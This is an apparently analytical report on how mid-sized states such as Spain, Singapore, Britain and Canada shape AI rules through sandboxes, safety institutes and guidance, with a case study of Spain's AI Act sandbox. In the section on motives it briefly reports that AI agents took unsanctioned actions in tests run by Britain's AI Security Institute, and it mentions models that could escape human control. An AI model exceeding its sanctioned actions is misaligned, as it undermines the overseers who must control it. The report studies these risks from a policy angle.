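# How mid-sized states gain influence over AI rules through early experimentation

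## What are mid-sized states trying to influence?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people in nearly every other country use them. Governments in those other countries have to decide how to regulate a technology that mostly comes from abroad. A few of them, including Spain, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Canada, ran trials, set up agencies and published advice before larger powers had settled on their own rules. Some of them hoped that others would follow.

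### Which states count as mid-sized

In AI policy, a mid-sized state is one that cannot match the United States or China in AI development or market size but has the money and expertise to act. Most writers call these states "middle powers", but they disagree on which countries qualify. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI develops and how governments manage it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) adds a more exact test, that no company headquartered in the country has trained a frontier model.

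Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the standard rises as models improve. Schwab and colleagues use a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, which they take from a 2025 California law. Canada is a borderline case because the Canadian company Cohere trains general-purpose models, but outside estimates put their training computation below this threshold.

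Chatham House lists all four countries as middle powers and gives their ranks in a 2024 index of AI capacity in 83 countries. Singapore ranks third, behind the United States and China. The United Kingdom is fourth, Canada eighth and Spain eighteenth. The index measures investment, innovation and use of AI, so a high rank doesn't guarantee political influence.

Their political positions differ even more than their ranks. Spain is the only one in the European Union (EU), so it must follow EU law on AI, which its ministers help to negotiate. Britain left the EU and has used its freedom to regulate less. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026) describes a British government that works closely with Washington and large American technology firms, and that joined the United States in refusing to sign an international AI agreement in Paris in 2025. Canada is trying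 to distance itself somewhat from the same firms. David Lametti, its ambassador to the United Nations, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) that his country does not want to "be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border", meaning the giant American cloud-computing companies. Singapore has neither a large home market nor a bloc that legislates on its behalf.

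Spain would succeed by changing how a law that already applies to it works in practice, while Singapore would have to persuade governments that have no obligation to follow its approach.

### Why they want influence

One motive is market access. An exporter in Toronto or Singapore would rather meet one set of requirements than a different set in every country. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre, gives two reasons why middle powers favour common international rules: such rules offer their own AI industry an opening, and they protect citizens and businesses from harm by foreign AI providers.

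The same report has a plausible account of why these governments tend to start with advice and trials instead of strict laws. They have little hold over the big foreign developers. If they press harder on the smaller firms at home, they put those firms at a further disadvantage. (Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, which is worth knowing when a report explains why light rules make sense.)

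The second motive is safety, especially that of models from abroad. A developer determines a model's abilities during training, and every product built on the model inherits them, including the dangerous ones. A government that only watches how local firms use AI may therefore notice a problem late. Schwab and colleagues report that AI agents have already taken unsanctioned action in testing. They say Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs in an account published in July 2026. Some policy experts also doubt that Washington will deal with such risks for everyone. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, a Canadian news report on a meeting in Ottawa, describes private fears that the United States is not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety.

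Mid-sized states also want status. Governments seldom admit this, so the evidence is mostly their own publicity. Singapore was unusually open about it. In *Singapore and World Economic Forum Driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020), its media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), said the country's approach could serve as a "common global reference point". Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, talks in a similar way about security. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she presents cooperation with France, Germany and Canada as a way to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate.

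These motives can conflict. A government that wants customers for its AI firms has reason to keep requirements light, but one that fears foreign models wants requirements that bind foreign developers, which are the ones it is least able to impose.

### Five possible targets

"AI rules" can mean any of five things that a state might try to influence, and success with one does not guarantee success with the others.

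The first is binding law. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's guide *Scope and objectives*.

Technical standards look duller but can matter nearly as much. They are specifications that experts agree on in bodies such as the joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. Firms may ignore them unless a law or contract relies on them. The AI Act does rely on them, since a company that follows the official European standards for high-risk systems is legally presumed to comply. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible for writing those standards, missed their August 2025 deadline, and the Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk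 rules.

Guidance is official advice on how to meet a rule or principle, and it is not binding by itself. The European Commission has published guidelines with practical examples of what the EU AI Act's bans cover. A company could disregard them, but it would then have to rely on its own lawyers' interpretation of the bans.

Testing practice is how evaluators examine a model. Britain's institute released a software platform called Inspect in 2024, and Heijmans and colleagues note that start-ups, academics, AI developers and foreign governments can all use it to assess what a model can do. If enough of them do so, British choices about how to test become common practice without a treaty or statute.

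Finally, mid-sized states try to influence norms, which are shared expectations about how states or companies should behave, whether or not a law requires it. In 2023, the G7 group of large advanced economies tried to establish norms for developers of the most advanced AI systems through the Hiroshima Process.

Most of what governments outside the two leading powers have produced so far is not legally binding. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the relevant texts of nineteen countries and the EU and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in their sample legally obliges a model's developer to evaluate it. Almost every body that tests models lacks the power to act on what it finds. The sample leaves out Spain and all military uses, but it includes the other three countries. The findings suggest caution about the word "influence", because a government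 whose guidance spreads has changed the advice people receive, but not necessarily what they are required to do.

### Rules for uses and rules for models

Across those five targets, rules also differ in whether they concern what people use AI for or the underlying model. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) states that the AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

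Software that sorts job applications is a high-risk AI system under the Act, meaning that it has a sensitive use, such as hiring, credit or medical devices, and must meet detailed requirements. A regulator will ask whether the software treats applicants fairly and whether a person can step in. The software may well run on a large model from another company. That company faces different questions under rules for frontier models, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control, and these can't be answered by studying recruitment.

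The AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains both sets of duties, and they apply to companies outside the EU that sell into it. Providers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and technical documents, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. They must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets legal requirements, before selling the system. The European Commission says these duties start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. Both dates come from an amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The other duties have applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines by their ability to perform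 "a wide range of distinct tasks". These providers must document the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. A model whose training took more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against theft and attack.

The Act has no "frontier AI" category. Its nearest equivalent is this upper tier of general-purpose models. The European threshold is ten times lower than California's, so the two groups of models do not match exactly.

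Different authorities enforce the two halves. National regulators oversee most high-risk systems, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the models and has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. A member state that experiments early therefore learns mainly about the half its own regulators will enforce.

Timing also pushed the early experiments toward rules for how AI is used. When Canada and Singapore issued their first documents in 2019, the pressing questions were about automated decisions on benefits, loans and the like. In 2021 the Commission proposed an AI Act built around levels of risk in use. ChatGPT, which made general-purpose models a political subject, appeared only at the end of 2022. Of the four countries, only Britain started with frontier models. Any evidence that the other three influenced anybody therefore concerns, at least at first, rules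 for uses.

### Three kinds of early experiment

A pilot programme lets a government try out a rule, or a way of supervising it, on a few volunteers. The usual form is the regulatory sandbox, in which firms develop or test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. The AI Act sets out the procedure in *Chapter VI*, reproduced as amended on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The firm and the regulator first agree a plan that sets the aims, conditions, methods and duration. The firm then builds or tests its system, sometimes in real-world conditions, while the regulator advises on risks and legal requirements. At the end the regulator writes an exit report, which the firm may use as evidence in its conformity assessment. Every member state must have a sandbox running or join another country's by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. The Act's definition covers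 AI systems and does not mention models on their own, so this type of sandbox is poorly suited to examining a frontier model before release.

An early agency builds staff and skills before there is a law to enforce. The main example is the AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

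Published guidance is the easiest of the three to influence, since a government only has to write a good document that others are willing to read. Singapore announced its first framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos. IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) invited companies to adopt it on a trial basis and send comments.

| State | Date | Early experiment |
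|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2019 | Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
| Singapore | 2019 and 2022 | Model AI Governance Framework; AI Verify testing toolkit |
| Spain | 2022 to 2026 | Pilot of an AI regulatory sandbox |
| United Kingdom | 2023 | AI Safety Institute |

Canada's entry fits the scheme badly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect on 1 April 2019, requires the federal departments it covers to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before putting an automated decision system into use. It does not bind companies or foreign governments, so for them it is closer to published guidance, a worked example they can copy, adapt or ignore.

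## How can one country's trial change another country's rules?

If a government publishes a directive much like Canada's two years after Canada did, its officials may have copied the Canadian text. They may also have faced the same complaints about automated decisions on benefits and reached the same answer on their own. Political scientists faced the problem of telling these cases apart long before AI, when they studied the spread of tax cuts, privatisation and investment treaties, and their explanations apply fairly well to AI rules.

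### Learning, imitation, competition and coercion

Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government to others. In *Introduction*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) use the term more strictly, only when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". They wanted to know why so many countries turned to free markets and democracy in the 1980s and 1990s. Adoption followed an S-shaped curve, in which a few countries moved hesitantly at first, many then followed quickly, and the pace levelled off. Copying produces that shape, but so can a shock that hits every country at once, such as a fall in transport costs. The default explanation is therefore that each government decided alone, and anyone who claims diffusion needs evidence strong enough to reject it.

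A government learns when evidence from abroad changes its beliefs about what works, so the early state has to supply results. Officials elsewhere start with a rough idea of which policy is best, and each new result shifts that idea or makes them surer of it. This process can go wrong if the pioneer never evaluates its trial. It can also go wrong because officials can't read everything, so they rely on famous cases or on the country next door. They may also notice only what they expect to find. In research that Simmons and colleagues summarise, rich countries considering cuts to their public sectors took note when cuts seemed to help the economy, but discounted evidence that bigger public sectors helped growth.

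Imitation doesn't require evidence that a policy works. A government copies the policy because its peers, or experts it respects, see it as what a competent modern state does. The state that acted first supplies a text and a name that are easy to borrow. Policies adopted this way tend not to change much in practice. For example, many countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in the developed ones.

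A government may also copy a policy because it fears losing business to the country that already has it. Developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties once their closest rivals for trade and capital had signed. Similarly, a small state that offers AI start-ups quick approval or free legal advice could attract them, and its neighbours might match the offer if they believed firms would move. This kind of competition spreads policies that investors like, which aren't always the ones a safety regulator would choose.

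Coercion is mostly available to strong states and to lenders such as the International Monetary Fund, which can make refusing a policy worse for a weaker government than adopting it. Mid-sized states seldom have that option with AI, so coercion matters here mainly as a rival explanation. If the United States was already pressing for a rule, a pilot in Singapore deserves less credit for it. Simmons and colleagues expect anyone who alleges coercion to name the state that applied the pressure, show that it wanted the policy and trace how the pressure was applied. Claims about gentler influence should meet a similar standard.

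### The advantage of a large market

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argues that the European Union can change foreign rules without international institutions or other nations' cooperation. A foreign manufacturer that wants European customers has to meet European rules. If separate versions of a product are expensive to make, the manufacturer sells the European version everywhere. It then has a reason to ask its own government for the same rules, so that its competitors at home bear the same cost.

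This works only if the market is too big to abandon and the regulator has the skill and political will to set strict rules. The rules must also govern something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers, and companies must find it impractical to treat one region differently from the rest.

Singapore, Britain and Canada have skilled regulators but lack large markets, so a developer that dislikes the rules in one of them can withdraw and lose only a small share of its customers. Spain is a partial exception because it belongs to the EU. Otherwise, a mid-sized state's influence depends on others choosing to use what it has made.

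### First drafts in standards bodies

The best-documented benefit of acting early comes through technical standards. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) reports that ISO and IEC produce about 80% of international product standards. World Trade Organization rules require member states to base technical regulations that affect trade on international standards whenever possible. A voluntary standard can therefore become part of the law in a country that had no part in writing it.

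The procedure favours those who take part from the start or, as Büthe and Mattli put it, "you have to play to win". Someone proposes a new standard, a working group of experts drafts it, a committee refines it, and the national bodies comment and then vote, with one vote per country. The experts settle the scope and basic principles early and the details later. Once they have settled an issue, nobody can reopen it unless the members reject the whole draft. Objections count only if they give a technical reason.

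A state that experiments early can supply the first draft of a standard, along with people who already know the subject and can afford to attend meetings for years. This influences other countries' rules only if their delegates accept the draft and lawmakers or large customers then rely on the finished standard.

Büthe and Mattli tested their account with a survey in 2001 and 2002, which drew 1,385 responses from standards managers and experts at manufacturers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. Of the European firms, 79% rated involvement, including early involvement, as important or very important to their success when they influenced a standard, as did 73% of the American firms. By the public comment stage, the last point at which a firm can change the text, 83% of the European firms knew about a coming standard that affected them, compared with fewer than 70% of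 the American firms.

The explanation for the gap is encouraging for smaller countries because it lies in how standards bodies are organised. European states usually have one national body, which passes information down and settles on a common position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, and its economic power didn't make up for the poor coordination. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), the same two scholars add that American interests tend to win in international accounting standards, where American institutions are better organised. In *Setting International Standards*, Mattli and Büthe (2003) call the role of these institutional differences "largely accidental", since countries built their national bodies long before anyone knew they would matter internationally. A government with a slow or divided standards body may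 therefore get little from a clever AI pilot.

These are firms' own accounts of their success, and the firms made products such as chemicals, steel and medical devices. Büthe and Mattli left out management standards, which describe how an organisation should run a process and make up a large part of AI standardisation. But the rule against reopening settled questions applies to management standards too, and it is the strongest reason to think early drafts matter.

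### Local trials and joint revision

A state in a larger system can try to influence revisions to a shared rule. *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2011) describes an arrangement called experimentalist governance, in which central and local authorities agree on broad goals and provisional measures of success. Each local authority pursues the goals in its own way. In return, it must regularly report its results and let its peers compare them with those of other approaches. The central and local authorities then revise the goals, measures and procedures based on what they found.

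*New Architecture of Experimentalist Governance*, an earlier paper by Sabel and Zeitlin, lists "good water status" among the goals that EU institutions and member states set together and national authorities then pursue as they see fit. A country with a good method for cleaning rivers doesn't have to advertise it, because the other countries have to look at its results anyway.

An ordinary pilot does not oblige anyone to look at its results. The early state supplies a method and some evidence, but a body with power over the common rule has to take them up. The AI Act contains parts of such a system. National authorities run the sandboxes, and *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that they must report to EU-level bodies. Spain has tried to use this reporting channel.

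No comparable authority exists between Singapore and the United States. Sabel and Zeitlin think similar arrangements can still grow across borders, and they sketch seven ways this happens. The most relevant is public comparison of rival schemes. Two competing labels for sustainable timber became more alike after retailers and government buyers compared them. The industry-backed scheme raised its standards, and the other made certification cheaper and more practical. In AI policy, governments make similar comparisons in a crosswalk, a document that matches one framework's requirements to another's. However, buyers could put pressure on the timber schemes by switching labels, and the frameworks in a crosswalk may face no such pressure.

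Such arrangements can fail to start. When there are too many participants, they can't agree on goals, and a single powerful state can block a proposal even if it can't impose its own. Sabel and Zeitlin also conceded in 2011 that several of their examples were new and that nobody yet knew how well they would work.

### The spread of norms

Some early experiments aim to shape expectations rather than any particular rule. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Finnemore and Sikkink describe norms as having a life cycle. First, people with strong convictions, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, promote a norm through existing organisations such as the United Nations. At this stage, governments sign up for domestic reasons. If enough of them do so, the norm passes a tipping point and begins to "cascade", as more governments join because of international pressure, even where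 nobody at home is asking for it. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted.

A mid-sized state can supply wording, energetic officials and a place to meet, perhaps for talks that both the United States and China would attend. Other governments must then repeat the wording and eventually act on it. Many norms never reach the tipping point. Even when one does, governments may sign on without changing anything, as with the welfare treaties.

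Norms are also hard to detect. *Finnemore and Sikkink*, an online summary of the article, raises the objection that the reasoning is circular, because it uses a behaviour as proof of the norm that is meant to explain it. The objection has some force for AI, since a developer that publishes a safety framework may be responding to a new norm, or to its lawyers, its customers or a forthcoming statute.

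### The case against going first

Countries that act later can often learn from earlier trials without paying for them. The best evidence comes from finance, where regulators have run sandboxes for new "fintech" products such as payment apps and online lending. Developing and running a sandbox costs an estimated $25,000 to $1 million, according to the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), and many policymakers needed far more resources than they expected. Australia opened a sandbox in December 2016, but only one start-up used it in the first seven months, and the government had to rewrite the terms. In some countries, nobody was ready to apply, and the regulator closed the programme.

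Morocco's central bank studied the idea of a sandbox with help from the World Bank and dropped it, partly because results abroad looked "mixed and inconclusive" and partly because most of the applications it received fitted existing law. This is a clear case of learning from foreign trials, though it would not appear in a count of adopters. Rwanda went ahead after a practice exercise. World Bank staff spent four days presenting sandbox models from around the world, then took officials through five invented cases from application to exit. Rwanda's central bank used the exercise to clarify its goals, its application form and the waivers it could safely offer.

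The first country to try an idea doesn't always get the credit, either. The American consumer finance regulator started Project Catalyst, a programme for testing new financial products, in 2012. Britain made the idea famous four years later under a better name, the "regulatory sandbox".

An early design may also suit a technology that then changes, as happened with the 2019 documents on automated decisions.

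How much moving early matters depends on how a trial influences other countries. When countries learn from each other's trials, latecomers have an advantage because they see more results, but those who join an ISO committee late find the main questions already settled. An early experiment is therefore worth most when somebody else is about to settle the text of a standard or statute and has not yet decided what to put in it.

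### Four questions about influence

Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence, and they apply equally to Spain, Singapore, Britain and Canada.

1. Did the experiment come first? Publication dates are easy to check but can mislead, because officials may circulate drafts for years.
2. Does the later rule share specific content with it? Nearly every AI document mentions fairness and transparency, so those words prove little. An unusual definition or scoring method proves much more.
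3. Is there a documented route? This could be an acknowledgement, a formal submission, a training course or a person who worked on both texts.
4. Is there a better rival explanation? Both governments may have drawn on the same earlier source or reacted to the same event, or a larger power may have wanted the rule anyway.

If the trial came too late to have influenced the other country's rule, the claim of influence is false. The other tests only make influence more or less likely. When the trial and the rule share specific content, influence is plausible even if nobody knows how the ideas got from one country to the other. Contact between the two countries shows only that people talked, unless there is also shared content. Acknowledgements are weaker evidence than they seem, because drafters tend to thank everyone out of politeness, and a government's account of its own influence is unreliable.

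### Britain's 2016 sandbox as a trial case

The fintech sandbox is a good example because so many countries adopted it. Sir Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, took the idea from clinical trials of medicines (Ahern, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the programme in 2016. It let selected firms test new products on a small scale, under supervision, and advised them on rules written without such products in mind. The FCA needed no new law to do this. One of its legal objectives was to promote competition, and the sandbox was meant to help new firms enter the market.

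By 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries, according to its blog post *Four years and counting*. More than half dated from 2018 and 2019, and about 70% were in emerging and developing economies. The total is slightly overstated because it includes programmes that regulators had announced but not yet opened, and it lists several countries more than once. Ahern later found fintech sandboxes in nineteen EU member states, about 70% of the EU's members.

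The dates mostly support the idea that other countries followed Britain. Project Catalyst came earlier, but without the name or format that others adopted. Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia, Australia and Abu Dhabi all had sandboxes by the end of 2016. Regulators who moved that fast may have borrowed from British plans, which were public in 2015, or may already have had similar work under way.

Nearly every country that adopted the regulatory sandbox kept the name, the supervision and a time limit, but their versions share little else. The time limit ranges from two weeks to two years. Australia's first version let any eligible firm begin testing once it had notified the regulator, whereas Britain chose its participants. Malta and Lithuania used theirs to promote blockchain products. Regulators also disagree about whether a sandbox should relax any rules.

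The World Bank reports that "a desire to emulate country peers" motivated some authorities, and its own staff took the idea to Rwanda and Morocco. This is good evidence that countries copy each other, but it doesn't establish that a given country copied Britain, because by 2018 a regulator had dozens of models to choose from.

The main rival explanation is that fintech was booming, so regulators everywhere faced the same awkward new firms. The boom explains the demand for a regulatory response, but Britain's influence on the form of that response is hard to deny, because dozens of authorities chose the same label and much the same format within four years when they could have issued guidance, changed their licences or waited.

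The timing of sandboxes' spread fits imitation better than learning, probably with some competition for start-ups. If regulators had been learning, good results should have come before sandboxes spread so widely, but they didn't. In 2020, with 57 countries already on its list, the World Bank thought it was too early to conclude whether sandboxes were worth their cost, and policymakers gave mixed reports on whether they had increased competition. Five years later, Ahern found little empirical research on their effects, apart from studies linking sandboxes to higher venture investment.

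The European Commission included AI sandboxes in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Marcelin, a parliamentary researcher, and Ahern, a law professor, both trace the idea back to British fintech, but they wrote later and neither cites a drafter who confirms it. The European Parliament had been asking for sandboxes since 2019, and by 2021 many member states had financial ones, so the Commission could have found the model within the EU. Britain was also still a member state when it launched the original sandbox. The AI Act's sandboxes very likely derive from the British one, but probably by way of several other governments.

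The sandbox changed as it moved from British financial regulation to the EU's AI Act. British regulators used it to fit new products into old rules, and firms could test without what the World Bank calls "all the normal regulatory consequences". The AI Act version helps firms comply with a new law written for their technology. Ahern points out that it can't relax legal rules for participants, and that completing it gives a firm no legal presumption that its system conforms. It also covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, a much wider field than finance. The London sandbox was a regulator's own initiative, but the AI Act requires every EU member state to provide one.

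A sandbox is a procedure that a government can use with strict or lenient rules. The count of 57 countries shows that a mid-sized state can spread a procedure quickly, with little market power and before anyone knows how well it works. The count doesn't show that those countries adopted British views on which risks matter or how much a firm must do about them. Establishing that would require comparing the countries' rules clause by clause.

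## Did Spain's sandbox shape how the EU AI Act is applied?

Spain designed its AI sandbox to influence rules that other countries have to follow, and a clause-by-clause comparison is possible in its case. The Spanish government and the European Commission presented the pilot in Brussels on 27 June 2022, more than two years before the AI Act came into force. Under the plan, a few companies in Spain would try to comply with the Act early, and officials would turn the lessons into advice for companies and regulators across the EU.

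The pilot produced detailed advice that anyone can use. Its effect on the EU's rules is much harder to find. The Commission's sandbox rules resemble Spain's in several places, but most of the similarities have a simpler explanation than Spanish influence.

### Thirty months late

According to the European Commission's *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented* (2022), the original plan was to begin tests in October 2022 and produce results in the second half of 2023, during Spain's presidency of the Council of the EU. Spain would spend about €4.3 million of its EU recovery money over roughly three years. Other member states could follow or join the pilot, and the Commission thought it might grow into a Europe-wide sandbox.

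The government didn't put a draft decree to public consultation until May 2023, according to the Spanish law firm Garrigues. In August it approved the statute of AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto*, 2023). Pinsent Masons' *Spain legislates for first EU AI Act regulatory sandbox* describes AESIA as the first regulator of its kind in the EU. The decree creating the sandbox followed in November (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre*, 2023).

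Another thirteen months passed before companies could apply. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation announced up to twelve places (*The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service launches the first call*, 2024) and received 44 applications, though a history of the pilot in one of AESIA's guides (2025) counts only 41 evaluated proposals. The twelve chosen systems started in April 2025, thirty months later than planned. AESIA published sixteen guides that December. The sandbox closed on 12 June 2026, when eleven systems received diplomas, as the ministry reported in *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026).

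The title of that announcement overstates how new Spain's sandbox was. Marcelin notes that Britain and Norway already had sandboxes for AI products. Spain's was the first built around the AI Act.

Because of the delay, Spain missed its best chance to influence the Act itself. The sandbox's results were due in the second half of 2023, while governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating, but no company entered the sandbox until long after they had settled the text.

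The Spanish pilot may still have influenced the Act's requirement that member states set up sandboxes. The Commission's proposal only encouraged them to do so, and Garrigues attributes the change to amendments of June 2023, a year after the pilot's launch in Brussels. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, spoke at that launch, according to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2022). But the Parliament had been asking for sandboxes since 2019, and the pilot had no results by June 2023. At most, it served as an example of a government willing to try a sandbox.

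The delay did less harm to the companies the guides were meant to help, because the EU later postponed the high-risk duties for sensitive uses such as hiring. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the July 2026 amendments moved the date to December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Companies selling such systems therefore had the guides about two years before the duties applied.

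Waiting also let the participants work from the final law. The 2023 decree used the Council's negotiating position of November 2022, so a pilot that ran on schedule would have tested provisions that later changed.

Some of the work has dated anyway. The amendments reduced the AI Act duties that apply to machinery, one of the six sectors in the sandbox, and narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which AESIA illustrates in its guide with a sensor on an insulin pump. AESIA had promised to update the guides once the amendments passed. There is also less urgency for the participants. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a system for a sensitive use that is already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. (Systems for public authorities must comply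 by August 2030 in any case.)

### What the companies did

In a manual for the programme's checklists, AESIA (2025) calls the sandbox "a theoretical testing environment". Companies in Spain received training, compared their systems with the Act's requirements, planned changes and then rehearsed a conformity assessment, rather than having officials watch their products at work, as the word "sandbox" suggests. Forty independent experts advised them, although the government appointed the group only in June 2025, two months after the programme began.

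AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) makes the sandbox sound more hands-on. It defines the sandbox as a place to test a system "under real conditions" and reports checks on robustness, error rates and demographic bias. Both descriptions could be accurate if companies ran technical tests on their own systems and brought the results to the rehearsal. But the announcement gives no figures, so another regulator can't learn from it how often the systems failed or whom they disadvantaged.

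The central tool is a set of Excel workbooks, one for each of twelve requirements:

- quality management
- risk management
- human oversight
- data and data governance
- transparency
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- records
- technical documentation
- monitoring after the product goes on sale
- management of serious incidents

Each workbook summarises the relevant article of the Act and suggests measures for meeting it, with questions to help a company judge whether it already takes them. The company rates each measure's difficulty as high, medium or low and assigns it one of eight "maturity levels", which are really labels for different situations. L1 means that the company has neither documented nor implemented the measure, L5 that it has done both, and L8 that the system doesn't need the measure. The workbook uses the answers to build an adaptation plan, and the company adds deadlines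 and workload estimates.

### A hiring system on the checklist

A hypothetical company in Zaragoza that sells software for ranking job applicants would be similar to real sandbox participants. According to Ahern, one participant's system checked applications against job requirements, and another matched freelancers with projects.

The company opens the workbook on human oversight. Under the decree, people must be able to supervise the system through a suitable interface while it is in use. If they can't do so in real time, the provider has to say so in the information it gives users. The Zaragoza software ranks applications overnight and a recruiter sees the list in the morning, so the company has to disclose that the ranking can't be supervised in real time. It then works through the suggested measures. The measures below are also invented, but the levels are AESIA's.

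| Measure | Difficulty | Maturity level | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters can overrule the ranking | Low | L6: implemented, not documented | Write instructions and records |
| Recruiters learn not to trust the ranking too readily | Medium | L1: neither documented nor implemented | Design and introduce training |
| An alarm alerts a supervisor to faults at once | Low | L8: not necessary | None, since the ranking runs overnight |

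The company may also propose its own measure. For example, it might have a recruiter read a random sample of rejected applications each week without seeing the software's scores. The company describes the practice in a file, marks which parts of the article it addresses and submits the file to the ministry, whose experts accept or reject the measure. According to the manual, an accepted measure can then be applied "in Spain and Europe". This part of the method has the most potential to influence other countries, because it collects solutions that officials hadn't thought of.

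After making the changes, the company assesses its own compliance and files the evidence. Officials examine the documents, mainly those on quality management, technical design and monitoring after sale. If they are satisfied, the company presents its assessment to them and defends it. If they aren't, it must correct the problems within three months or leave the sandbox. Passing has no legal effect outside the programme.

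All this would help a small firm that is new to product-safety law, but it is weaker evidence of the law's effects. An L5 rating for the first measure would show that recruiters can overrule the ranking and that the company has documented this, but not whether recruiters ever do so or whether the applicants who benefit are the ones the software treated unfairly.

### Comparison with the Commission's sandbox rules

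The manual lists "Influence the development of the European implementing acts and standardisation processes" among the sandbox's aims. Implementing acts are binding, detailed rules that the Commission adopts under an existing law. The obvious one to examine is the act on sandboxes.

The European Commission published a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), on 2 December 2025 and adopted the final version, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site about EU law, reproduces the final version's recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain the lawmakers' reasons.

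The dates allow for Spanish influence. The decree came two years before the draft. The guides came two weeks after the draft, but the Commission was taking comments until 13 January 2026, according to its notice *Regulatory Sandboxes*, so the guides could have affected the final version.

| Point | Spain's decree, 2023 | Commission's draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Products already on sale | Eligible if undergoing substantial changes | Eligible if due for substantial modification |
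| Joint applications | Users may take part with the provider | Deployers may apply with the provider |
| Selection criteria in both | Innovation, public benefit, maturity | Innovation, public benefit, maturity |
| Other selection criteria | Explainability, fit with Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, variety of systems | Need for regulatory help, potential for regulatory learning |
| Location of applicants | Spain, or a group led by an entity based there | Anywhere, but those without an EU office pay a fee and appoint a representative |
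| Legal effect of finishing | None outside the sandbox | No presumption that the system conforms |

The closest match between the Spanish decree and the Commission's text is the exception for products already on sale. It is specific, and not an obvious one to make in a programme for systems that haven't reached the market. But the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, so the Commission's lawyers could have arrived at the exception without reading the decree.

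The other matches are weaker. The Act itself allows joint applications and rules out a presumption of conformity. Ahern points out that innovation was already a common entry test in the fintech sandboxes. The Commission's list omits the most distinctive Spanish criteria, explainability and the Charter of Digital Rights, which would have been the clearest evidence that it used the decree as a model.

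One addition to the final version seems a little more likely to have come from Spain. The recitals now state that a system may count as innovative because of "novel measures aimed to ensure compliance" with the law. The draft didn't include this, and the Spanish checklists had invited companies to propose such measures. The timing also fits, but the idea is not unusual enough to establish that it came from Spain.

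Both versions also encourage pilot projects in countries that have yet to designate their authorities. Spain had the only AI Act sandbox known to be running when the Commission wrote the draft, so officials probably had it in mind. That gives Spain some recognition, but neither version includes guidance for other countries to follow Spain's approach.

The final recitals depart from Spanish practice in some respects. Under these recitals, sandboxes should focus on points where the law is uncertain, whereas Spain's checklists cover every high-risk requirement, whether or not it is clear. The Commission also wants authorities to publish reports in a language that many foreign companies understand. The Spanish decree required participants to communicate with officials in Spanish, although AESIA has since issued its guides in English.

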